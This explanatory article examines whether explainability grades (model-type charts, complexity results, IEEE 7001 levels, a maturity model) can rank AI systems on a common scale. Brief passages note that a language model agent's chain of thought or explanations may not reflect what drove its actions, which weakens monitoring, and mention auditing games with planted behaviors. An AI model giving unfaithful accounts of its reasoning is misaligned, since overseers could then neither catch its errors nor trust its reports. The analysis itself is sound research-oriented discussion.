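# Can explainability be ranked on a common scale across different AI systems?

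## What a common scale of explainability would have to do

Explainability is how well a given audience can come to understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves as it does. That understanding can come from reading the model itself, reading documents about it, or looking at an explanation that another program has added. A bank may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. An overseer, which can be a person or an AI model, has to detect errors or misbehavior in another system.

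People also grade explainability. Review papers include charts that rank kinds of model from easy to hard to understand. Standards contain numbered levels, maturity models grade organizations, and researchers compute interpretability scores for single networks and monitoring scores for language models. These grades share a vocabulary, so a reader could easily assume that a 4 on one scale means the same as a 4 on another. It is an open question whether any of these grades means the same thing across systems, tasks and audiences, and whether a system with a higher grade is easier to oversee.

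Three imaginary systems will serve as examples. A bank scores loan applications with a decision tree, a model that applies a fixed series of yes-or-no tests to the applicant's data. A factory uses an image classifier, which is a neural network, to sort photographs of metal parts into sound and cracked. A trading company handles its invoices with a language model agent, which is a language model that can take actions such as sending email.

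### Three words that authors use differently

From here on, interpretability means how far people can understand the internal workings of a trained model. Transparency means how much relevant information about a system reaches the people who need it. A system can easily have one without the other. If the bank keeps its tree secret, the model is interpretable but the system is not transparent. The developer of the invoice agent might publish two hundred pages on training and testing even though nobody can follow what the network computes.

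Other sources define these terms differently. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses explainability as the umbrella term for the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute NIST is now revising, matches each term to a question, in which transparency answers "what happened", explainability "how", and interpretability "why". In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses interpretability for how a model works, and transparency for how people designed, tested and govern it. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses transparency in nearly the opposite sense, to mean an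 understanding of the model's own mechanism. It divides this into being able to step through the whole model, to make sense of each part, or to prove things about the training procedure.

Practitioners don't agree on the terms either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 industry experts and researchers to define explainability and interpretability and explain the difference, and found no consensus. The sample is small, but *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes the same inconsistency across the published literature. Two organizations can therefore both give a high grade for "transparency" even though one examined a model's mechanism and the other its documentation.

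### Ways of explaining a model

A post hoc explanation is one computed after training, for a model that does not explain itself. Suppose the bank replaced its tree with a neural network and then trained a small tree to imitate the network on 10,000 past applications. If the two agree on 9,400 of them, the small tree is a fair summary, but 600 applicants would get an explanation of a decision the network did not make. Even where the two agree, the network may have reached its decision in a different way. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Lipton pointed out that the post hoc approach is attractive because it does not affect the model's accuracy. But developers may, deliberately or not, optimize for explanations that are plausible and misleading.

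Feature attribution is a post hoc explanation that gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to one output. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, do this for text by altering words and recording how the prediction changes, as Dhaini and colleagues describe. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a spam probability of 0.9 when it contains both "free" and "prize", 0.5 with "prize" alone, 0.2 with "free" alone and 0.1 with neither. Starting from both words, deleting "free" lowers the probability by 0.4 and deleting "prize" lowers it by 0.7. These add up to more than 0.8, the difference between having both words and having neither. SHAP builds on a rule from game theory that averages the effect of adding each word over every possible order. That gives "free" (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25 and "prize" (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55, which add up to 0.8. Both calculations are reasonable, but they give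 different numbers, as attribution methods also do on real models. For the factory's photographs, the numbers form a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the pixels.

Internal features come from looking inside the network. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. An internal feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, or a single unit, that researchers treat as standing for one concept. One tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a few active features at a time. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f, and in a common version of the recipe training minimizes

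‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared error keeps the copy close to the original, and the term with λ keeps most entries of f at or near zero. In the invoice agent, a researcher might find an entry that is active mostly on text about changed bank details and label it accordingly. The label is the researcher's interpretation of the examples. To learn whether the agent relies on that feature when it pays or withholds payment, the researcher has to alter the activation and see what the agent does.

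A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Before paying, the invoice agent might write that the supplier's account number differs from last month's and that it should ask a human. Someone with no training in machine learning can read that, but the text can leave out what drove the action, so faithfulness is a concern here too. Chains of thought matter a good deal for monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect a system's misbehavior from what it is allowed to see.

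Monitors and auditors differ in how much of a system they may see, and the term "black box" is ambiguous here because it has two meanings. The 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC document uses "closed box" for a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and "opaque box" for one whose decision process is not intelligible. The bank's secret tree is closed, but its decision process is intelligible. A neural network may be opaque even if anyone can download it. Below, "black-box tools" use only a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box tools" read or change its internals.

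### What the grade is a grade of

People grade at least five different kinds of things for "explainability". A chart that puts decision trees above neural networks grades types of model, including trees that nobody has trained yet. The bank's tree is one trained model, and it may be a poor example of its type because with twelve levels of questions it can have 2¹² = 4,096 end points. Lipton argued that sufficiently deep trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks.

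An explanation method, such as SHAP, is a third object to grade. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate such methods, found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and merged them into 41. One can also grade a whole system together with its documents, as the IEEE 7001 standard does with numbered levels for each audience. Or one can grade a developer's practices, such as whether the company records its tests and names somebody responsible for the results.

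A good grade for one of these does not imply a good grade for the others. A developer with excellent records may ship an agent that nobody can interpret. An attribution method that scores well for faithfulness may help little with a loan model whose inputs are anonymous codes, because the loan officer gets accurate numbers next to meaningless labels.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years its members still disagreed, mostly about what "measurement" meant. The psychologist Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by classifying scales by what one can establish about the things they measure.

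Nominal scales are the lowest level and use numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale requires a way to tell which of two things has more of the quality. The classic example is the hardness scale for minerals, which shows which of two minerals is harder but not by how much. An interval scale also requires equal differences. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

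Each type of scale can also be renumbered in certain ways without losing information. A ratio scale allows multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, and an ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes the principle Stevens drew from this, that one should use only statistics that come out the same under every legitimate numbering.

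Averages of ordinal grades fail that requirement. Suppose system A has grade 1 for one audience and 4 for another, and system B has 3 for both. B has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. If the top grade is relabeled 10 instead of 4, which an ordinal scale permits, A has the higher average, 5.5 to 3, even though neither system has changed.

Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. Statisticians including Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, have attacked his whole typology of scales. The two objected in particular to using it to guide the design of statistical software. But the reversal in the example doesn't depend on the typology. Anyone who averages explainability levels still has to justify scoring the top level as 4 rather than 10.

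Ratios of prediction accuracy also don't measure how much better people understand one model than another. If people correctly predict 90% of one model's yes-or-no outputs and 60% of another's, their accuracy is 1.5 times as high on the first. But coin flips would get about 50%. People's improvement over that is four times as large on the first model, at 40 percentage points compared with 10.

### Three tests for a common scale

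A common scale has to order systems consistently. Even an ordinal scale requires that any two systems be comparable and that the order never run in a circle: if A is more explainable than B, and B more than C, then A must be more explainable than C. With a single audience this may be easy enough. With several it can break down, as it does if three people rank the three imaginary systems like this:

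| Audience | Most explainable | Middle | Least explainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan applicant | Decision tree | Agent | Image classifier |
| Office manager | Agent | Image classifier | Decision tree |
| Machine learning engineer | Image classifier | Decision tree | Agent |

Each of the three has a reasonable view. The applicant sees only the twelve questions that led to the refusal. The manager can read the agent's chain of thought in plain English and partly interpret a heat map on a photograph, but can't interpret a tree full of credit-bureau codes. The engineer built the classifier and can experiment on it freely, but faces 4,096 end points in the tree and can reach the agent only through a supplier's interface. Two of the three rank the tree above the agent, two rank the agent above the classifier, and two rank the classifier above the tree, so a majority vote produces a cycle.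 The glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes opacity depend on the subject for this sort of reason. One solution is to name a single audience and accept that the grade holds only for that audience. Another is to report a profile, with a separate grade for each audience or criterion, and not combine the grades into one number.

Different instruments should also produce roughly the same order if they measure the same thing. AI benchmarks often don't. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Those on one widely reported bias test were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Weak agreement does not show which benchmark is at fault, and both may be sound if they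 define the concept differently. Grades of explainability could disagree in the same way, because the definitions described above vary so widely.

A grade must also mean the same thing across architectures, tasks and audiences. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the definition from Meredith (1993). Write X for the score, ξ for the quality it is supposed to measure and g for a group. Then

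F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every score, every y and every g,

where F is the distribution of scores. Among systems that people understand equally well, in other words, a decision tree and a language model should have the same chances of each grade.

Similar ratings could reflect very different levels of understanding. Suppose reviewers rate from 1 to 5 how well they can follow the way a system reached its output, and their rating X depends on their real understanding ξ as X = α + λξ, ignoring noise. For decision trees, the rating might match understanding exactly, with α = 0 and λ = 1. For language models, fluent prose might raise most ratings and shrink the differences between them, with α = 3.5 and λ = 0.2. A language-model agent that reviewers barely understand (ξ = 1) would then score 3.7, almost as high as the 4 for a tree they understand well (ξ = 4).

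Sühr and colleagues argue mainly against giving language models tests built for humans. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may return a number even though the arm has no pulse. They raise the same question about comparisons between models. If a test lacks invariance, meaning it doesn't measure the same quality in the same way across groups, either the test is flawed or the quality differs between the groups. The second possibility could apply to explainability, since knowing why a decision tree refused a loan may not be the same sort of knowledge as knowing why an agent sent an email.

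The quality of an explanation can depend on the task, even for one person and one model. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine a user whose spam filter has flagged an email and list seven questions she might ask, including why the filter flagged this message, how it tells spam from other mail in general, and why its classification differs from hers. They argue that current explanation algorithms can answer only questions that come down to representing the model as a simple function of attributes people can interpret. A high grade on one of the seven questions therefore may not hold for the others.

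The last requirement is validity, which means that the grade must predict the outcomes people use it to judge. Validity depends on the use, so a grade could predict whether applicants can contest a refusal without predicting whether an overseer will catch an agent paying a fraudulent invoice. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive validity as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. It cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance and only 30% covered any human-centered evaluation. For oversight, the relevant outcome is whether overseers detect more errors and misbehavior in systems with higher grades, without raising too many false alarms. Researchers can check this directly in an auditing game, an experiment in which investigators look for a behavior planted in a model.

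A grade can also lose its validity once people have a reason to raise it. Lipton gave the example of credit scores, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This makes them no more able to repay, so the score may then predict repayment less well. An explainability grade that rewards pages of documentation would have the same problem, because a developer can add pages without anybody understanding the system better.

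## The view that kinds of model can be ranked

Developers can't easily inflate a grade for the kind of model with paperwork, because the grade depends only on what they trained. Grading also takes little work. Once a grader knows that the bank's model is a decision tree and the factory's image classifier is a neural network, they can place both on the scale without examining either.

The best-known ranking comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a program on explainable AI in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) plots kinds of model by learning performance and explainability. On its chart, deep learning is the most accurate and the hardest to explain, and decision trees are the reverse. Kinds such as random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, are in between. Linear models, which add up weighted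 inputs, have no label on DARPA's chart but appear on similar ones. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) merges several of these charts into one, where linear regression is the most explainable, followed by decision trees, support vector machines (which classify a case by the side of a boundary it falls on), ensembles such as random forests, and deep networks.

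Gunning and Aha called their graph "notional", so these positions are not measurements. Turek used the same word in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, on a later DARPA slide that dates the techniques to about 2016. The chart was meant to motivate the program, which aimed to develop new methods that would be easier to explain without losing performance. Gunning and Aha held that one has to judge explanations by how they help users, in experiments on satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. The ranking therefore needs a better argument than the chart, and there are two good ones, about what a person can work out by hand and about what a computer can work out at all.

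### Stepping through a model by hand

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through its calculations in reasonable time. A loan officer can do this with the bank's tree by answering twelve questions. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks that human limits keep plausible estimates within several orders of magnitude of each other. A language model with billions of weights is too large by any of those estimates.

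People seem to find it easier to work out the output of a tree or linear model than that of a neural network. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 people recruited online on decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regression, a linear model that turns its sum into a probability. Participants computed a model's output for one input, then worked out what it would be after a small change to that input. The data were artificial, with two to five inputs, so background knowledge was no help, and all three kinds of model could classify them perfectly. Participants did better with trees and logistic regression than with networks, which fits the usual ranking.

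Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations that each model performed on each input. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. This makes the ranking of kinds of model look less fundamental, because the count depends on the trained model and even on the input. In one of their decision trees, an input that stopped at depth 5 needed 17 operations and one that stopped at depth 10 needed 32.

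Suppose the bank replaced its tree with a linear model that adds up 300 weighted facts about the applicant. The tree reaches a decision in twelve questions, while the linear model needs 300 multiplications and 300 additions, so the tree is easier to run. But a full twelve-level tree contains 4,095 questions and the linear model only 301 numbers, so the linear model is easier to read from end to end. Lipton allowed for this by distinguishing the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction. A neural network with twelve inputs and three hidden units is smaller than both, with only 43 numbers.

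One could reply that the ranking holds for models of sensible size, which is how practitioners use it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limited the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But then the grade depends heavily on the size limit, and it applies to "trees up to depth 5" or "linear models with ten inputs" rather than to all trees or all linear models.

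Simulatability is also only one of Lipton's three notions of transparency. A survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges them as nested levels, so that a simulatable model must also have parts that people can explain and a training algorithm they can analyze. Lipton's own comparison of linear models and neural networks doesn't fit very well with ranking kinds of model by these levels. Linear models have the better understood training algorithm, but to match a network's accuracy they often need heavily engineered inputs that mean little to anybody, whereas networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. The ranking ignores the network's readable inputs because the network doesn't meet the lowest level, a training algorithm that people can analyze. Readable weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination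 may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity.

### How hard a model is for a computer to explain

Results from hand simulation depend on who the people are and how the researchers draw the model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model without using human participants. They choose a question that an explanation should answer and ask how hard it is for a computer to answer it about models of a given kind. If the question falls in a strictly lower complexity class for one kind than for another, they call the first kind more interpretable with respect to that question.

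Complexity classes sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. For problems in PTIME, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as n³, which computers can usually manage. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, cannot always find one quickly. Problems complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder, and would remain hard even for a machine that got instant answers to NP problems. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and researchers believe they are harder still.

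The models in this framework take n yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Take a toy linear model for loans that gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for having missed no payments and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves anyone with at least 6. An existing customer with a steady job, no home and a missed payment scores 5, so the model refuses her. She could ask three questions:

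- Minimum change required: is there an input y that differs from hers, x, in at most k places and has M(y) ≠ M(x)? For her k = 1 is enough, since owning a home would raise her score to 8.
- Minimum sufficient reason: are there k or fewer of her features whose values force the answer, whatever the others are? Here it takes two. Without a home and with a missed payment, nobody can score more than 5.
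- Count completions: if some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? Of the eight possible applicants with a steady job, the model approves six.

Barceló and colleagues proved results about decision trees, linear models (which they call perceptrons) and multilayer networks. Their results for trees also cover a somewhat broader class of branching diagrams.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
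|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, a program can find both the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the features by their effect on the score and starting from the top of the list. The refused applicant would gain 3 points from a home and 2 from a clean record, so the program considers the home first. Sorting does not solve the counting question, which amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. With 40 free features, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations.

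Counting is easy for trees because each end point covers a known share of the combinations and a program can add up the shares. Finding a tree's smallest sufficient reason is hard because there are exponentially many sets of features to try. Checking any one set is quick for a tree but hard for a network.

Networks are never easier than the other two kinds in this table, although they tie with linear models on counting. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked. A chart with a single explainability axis has to put either trees or linear models ahead, and these results don't justify either choice.

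The theory can also distinguish between networks. Barceló and colleagues used a finer method, which treats one part of the problem as small, to show that the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This holds under a further standard assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights. The finer method also qualifies the result on counting. A program can count completions quickly for a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, as in the toy example, but the same restriction on weights does not help with networks.

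It is not very surprising that networks never come out ahead, because a linear model is a network without hidden layers, and Barceló and colleagues prove that networks can efficiently imitate any Boolean circuit. The hardest networks must therefore be about as hard as the hardest models of the simpler kinds. This is little evidence of how a typical network compares with a typical tree. The classes also measure work relative to the size of the model, which favors trees because they can be far larger than networks that do the same task. For example, a tree needs 2²⁰ end points, over a million, to decide whether an odd number of 20 facts are true, whereas a network can do it with 20 hidden units.

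### More questions, more orders

Barceló and colleagues warned that their comparisons depend on the questions chosen, and later work supports this. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, took five questions about single predictions and added a version of each about the whole model. One of the whole-model questions is which features are enough to settle the output for every possible input. Linear models are strictly easier than trees on one of the ten questions, trees are strictly easier on five, and the two tie on four. Networks are never in a lower complexity class than either, but they tie with linear models on six.

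Trees' advantage comes mostly from questions about the whole model. A single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but the whole model has exactly one, which a program can find in polynomial time if the model is a tree. For linear models, this task is in the same complexity class as for networks. So a bank that wants to explain individual refusals has some reason to prefer a linear model, while an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model ever uses has reason to prefer a tree.

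Single labels on the chart also cover very different cases. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied models that vote. The minimum-change problem is NP-complete even for two linear models voting together. For tree ensembles, the number of trees matters most, because the time their algorithms need grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m end points each. Three trees with 4,096 end points each give 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. A hundred trees with only eight end points each give 2³⁰⁰, which is too many steps for any computer. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Someone who wanted to run the trees by hand would probably prefer shallow ones, so the two arguments for the ranking can lead to opposite choices.

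Additive models, which compute a separate function of each input and add up the results, are another example of models that people commonly regard as interpretable. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty of explaining them depends on the inputs and the functions. If each input has only a fixed set of possible values, a program can find minimum changes and sufficient reasons in polynomial time, even when the functions are neural networks. If the inputs are continuous, these tasks stay easy for smooth curves but become intractable for neural networks.

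The gap between trees and networks disappears for some questions. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) allow a sufficient reason to hold with a chosen probability instead of always. When that probability is averaged over a fixed dataset, a program can find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, in polynomial time, for any model, including networks. For a single prediction, the corresponding task is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

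None of this measures human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues say they don't offer it as the right definition of interpretability. A program could quickly return a smallest sufficient reason that lists 180 of an applicant's 200 features, but she would understand the decision no better. A question that is NP-hard in the worst case can also be easy to answer for the particular model a bank uses. The theory supports a conclusion that is narrower than the chart's but still useful. If an auditor needs guaranteed answers to a particular question, the kind of model affects whether anyone can compute them.

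### Is accuracy the price?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is often false, so developers of high-stakes systems should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. This argument keeps the division between interpretable and uninterpretable models. If anything, it makes the division more important, since a bank that loses no accuracy by using an interpretable model has little reason to use anything else.

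Herm and colleagues measured both axes on two medical tasks: detecting heart disease from 13 facts about each of 303 patients, and detecting tumors in 3,762 brain scans. They trained five kinds of model on each task and asked medical students to rate how well each model explained its predictions, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| Kind of model | Accuracy, heart | Accuracy, brain | Median rating, heart | Median rating, brain |
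|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 44% | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 58% | 6 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 66% | 3.5 | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 66% | 5 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 89% | 2 | 2 |

The heart results partly support Rudin. Only linear regression was significantly less accurate than the others, and Herm and colleagues conclude that deep learning may gain almost nothing on simple data. That conclusion seems too strong, because the tree was ten points less accurate than the network, and a significance test with 303 patients could easily miss a real difference of that size. The two kinds of model ranked most explainable in the merged chart were also the least accurate on both tasks.

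The network did far better than the simpler models on the scans. About 55% of the scans show no tumor, so a program that always answered "no tumor" would have beaten linear regression and nearly matched the tree. But this was hardly a fair test of Rudin's proposal, because the simpler models had to work from raw pixels. Rudin recommends models designed to be interpretable, including for computer vision, and the study had no such model for images.

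### What the medical students rated

The ratings come from 201 students in two groups, 100 for the heart task and 101 for the scans. Each student played a physician who could not hand the case to anyone else. The students saw all five models in random order and were not told how accurate they were. For each model, they saw a picture of how it had reached a prediction, in the form natural to that kind of model.

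The ratings formed three groups, with the two tree-based models at the top, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the deep network at the bottom. Under the merged chart, they should have fallen steadily from linear regression to the network. Linear regression did not come first, and the random forest, an ensemble, did about as well as a single tree. Ratings also varied with the data. The decision tree's median was 6 on the heart task but 4 on the scans, no higher than linear regression's on the heart task. An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), reported four other tests of the same idea, with different datasets and both high and low stakes, and concluded that recommendations based on the theoretical ranking do not generalize across applications.

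The students probably rated the forest highly because they saw only some of its 100 trees. The full forest would be very laborious to follow, and the complexity results place it well below a single tree.

The network's low rating also has a simple cause, since the students got no explanation from it. In a separate survey of 98 people, Herm and colleagues used the same brain-scan network and varied what they showed alongside its answer. With nothing added, the median rating was again 2. A "how" explanation, showing which areas of a scan matter to the model in general, raised it to 3. A "why" explanation, highlighting the areas that mattered for the scan at hand, raised it to 6, as did a display of similar scans with the model's answers. With the highlighting, the network scored two points more than the decision tree had on the same task, although the two figures come from different groups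 of people.

The ratings therefore apply to a model together with its display, and changing the display was enough to move a network from the bottom of the ranking to the top. They also measure only perceived quality, because Herm and colleagues studied which explanations people prefer, regardless of whether those explanations were correct. If the network had relied on a mark left by the scanner while the highlighting fell on the tumor, the students could not have noticed and might well have given it the same 6. The study also did not test whether the students understood the models better, learned anything over time or made better diagnoses. Herm and colleagues assumed that perception goes along with understanding and performance, but people can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

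## The view that written levels can grade a system for each audience

Standards writers grade the whole package, which includes the system, its manuals and records, and the tests its developer ran. A grade based on the kind of model would leave out the display that comes with it. They also give each audience its own scale, because a parent buying a robot toy and an investigator examining an accident need different information.

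The main example is IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE published in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and the reasoning behind it. "Autonomous" here covers chatbots and loan recommenders as well as robots, whether or not they use machine learning, so an assessor could apply the standard to the bank's tree, the factory's image classifier and the invoice agent.

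### Turning transparency into yes-or-no tests

Engineers can't measure transparency with a meter, as they can a robot's energy consumption, so the drafters looked for thresholds that an assessor can check. For example, a user's understanding of a robot depends a good deal on the manual. After an accident, an investigator may be able to reconstruct a detailed timeline or nothing at all.

The standard has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level describes a property in writing, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it.

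The drafters also chose to push designers further, rather than write levels on which most well-designed products of the time would score highly. Level 1 generally describes something that a good product already had or could easily add. Higher levels require more, and some needed techniques that were still in research, so the numbers partly reflect what was hard to build in 2021.

These are the levels for two of the groups, in a shortened version for robots:

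| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualization or simulation in place of a plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
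| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for visualizing the log |

Winfield and colleagues left level 5 for users undefined. The entry above comes from a slightly later draft, as quoted by Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) in *Mind The Gap*.

The investigators' scale is cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the requirements of the lower levels. The users' scale is not cumulative, because a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual, and a robot could answer questions without having either. A level 4 rating for users therefore shows only that the robot answers what-if questions.

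### A robot bear's profile

Winfield and colleagues tried the scales on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs over the internet.

- Users: the bear comes with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide, which meets levels 1 and 2.
- General public: it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, which meets level 1.
- Safety certifiers: it has a certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and its maker can show how it validated the design, which meets level 2.
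- Accident investigators: it has a data log, which meets level 2.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses: its maker can hand over an ethical risk assessment, which meets level 2.

Taking the highest level in each group gives the profile (2,1,2,2,2). The example assumes that the maker added the log after the risk assessment found that investigating an accident would be almost impossible without one.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a toy bear that came with only a manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system "compliant" without further detail would be misleading, and that a correct description gives its level for each group. They also stress that the groups are independent, so a high level for one is no reason to expect the same level for another.

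### What the yes-or-no test leaves open

Two systems at the same level can give people very different explanations. Level 4 for investigators, for example, requires the log to include reasons for decisions. The bank's tree can record the twelve answers that led to a refusal, and those are the whole reason. The factory's classifier can store a heat map and the invoice agent can save its chain of thought, but neither record is sure to be faithful. An assessor who checks only that the log contains reasons would pass all three. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, which should exclude false reasons. But to enforce that, the assessor would have to test faithfulness, which is much harder than checking whether a log exists.

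The users' levels are also out of date. Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today almost any language model agent can answer "why did you just do that?" in fluent sentences. The invoice agent could therefore reach level 4 with little extra work, whether or not its answers match what it computes. The bank's tree would give exact answers, but somebody would first have to build a question-and-answer screen for it.

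The drafters themselves weren't sure whether a raw log is enough or whether people also need an interpretation, which can introduce errors. They asked whether a deep network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it but not understand what the parts do together. They also struggled to decide what to require for some groups, because it was hard to foresee what those people would want the information for.

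Designers also have trouble with the test. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee saw one scenario from the standard's appendix, either content moderation on a video site or credit scoring at a lender, and one of the three levels for users, 1 to 3. The standard recommends all three levels for both scenarios. Only four interviewees thought the level was appropriate, while eleven thought so under certain conditions and seven did not.

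More than half said the levels gave too little information to build anything from. One software engineer said he could not answer yes or no for level 1, which in this draft asks for accessible information about how the system works. He first needed to know who the users were, what they needed to know and whether they preferred text or video.

The sample was small and mostly European, and nobody in it assessed a real system, so the study doesn't show how often two assessors would disagree. Its findings still count against a standard that bases its claim to objectivity on yes-or-no answers. The drafters might reply that IEEE 7001 is an umbrella standard. They hoped others would write more precise versions for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles.

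### Grading a project by its maturity

Software engineers already used levels, in the form of maturity models, to grade how well an organization runs its processes. Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to explainability in *A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications*. Their model, MM4XAI-AE, covers three dimensions, namely technical foundations, structured design and human-centered explainability. An expert checks an AI project for 23 indicators, each present or absent, and adds up points to get a score from 0 to 100.

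| Level | New indicators | Points each | Total for all indicators up to this level | Scores that earn this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Operational | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 to under 10 |
| 2 Justified | 12 | 1.67 | 30 | 10 to under 30 |
| 3 Formalized | 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 to under 60 |
| 4 Managed | 4 | 10 | 100 | 60 to 100 |

The first two levels mostly cover good data science, such as handling missing data and tuning the model. Level 3 introduces interpretation. Level 4 adds checks for bias, an explanation toolkit and explanations for non-experts.

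Under these cut-offs, a project that meets every indicator for levels 1 and 2 gets 30 points, which puts it in level 3 even if nobody has tried to interpret the model. One paper the experts graded, on predicting where amphibians live, came close. It met 15 of the first 16 indicators and none of the later ones, for a score of 28.37. If its developers had also deployed the model through a user-friendly service, it would have moved up to level 3, "formalized".

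The grades can also reverse the usual ranking of model types. A decision tree for predicting forest fires in Algeria scored 15.85, while a neural network for detecting computer intrusions scored 80.04. The intrusion paper described methods for explaining the network, and the experts found nothing comparable in the forest fire paper. MM4XAI-AE grades what a team did and wrote down, so a tree that people can read directly scores low if its developers never discuss interpretation.

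To validate the model, four AI experts graded 13 published papers from their text alone. They placed two papers at level 1, five at level 2, two at level 3 and four at level 4. Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the model can measure maturity. They acknowledge that more rigorous use would need several evaluators for each paper, and they report no figure for agreement between the experts.

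Small disagreements about scoring could change a system's level. Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues say in their discussion that a tuberculosis detector uses validated outside code, but their table of scores leaves out the 2.5 points for this. The detector has 9.17 points in the table, which puts it at level 1. The extra 2.5 points would put it at level 2.

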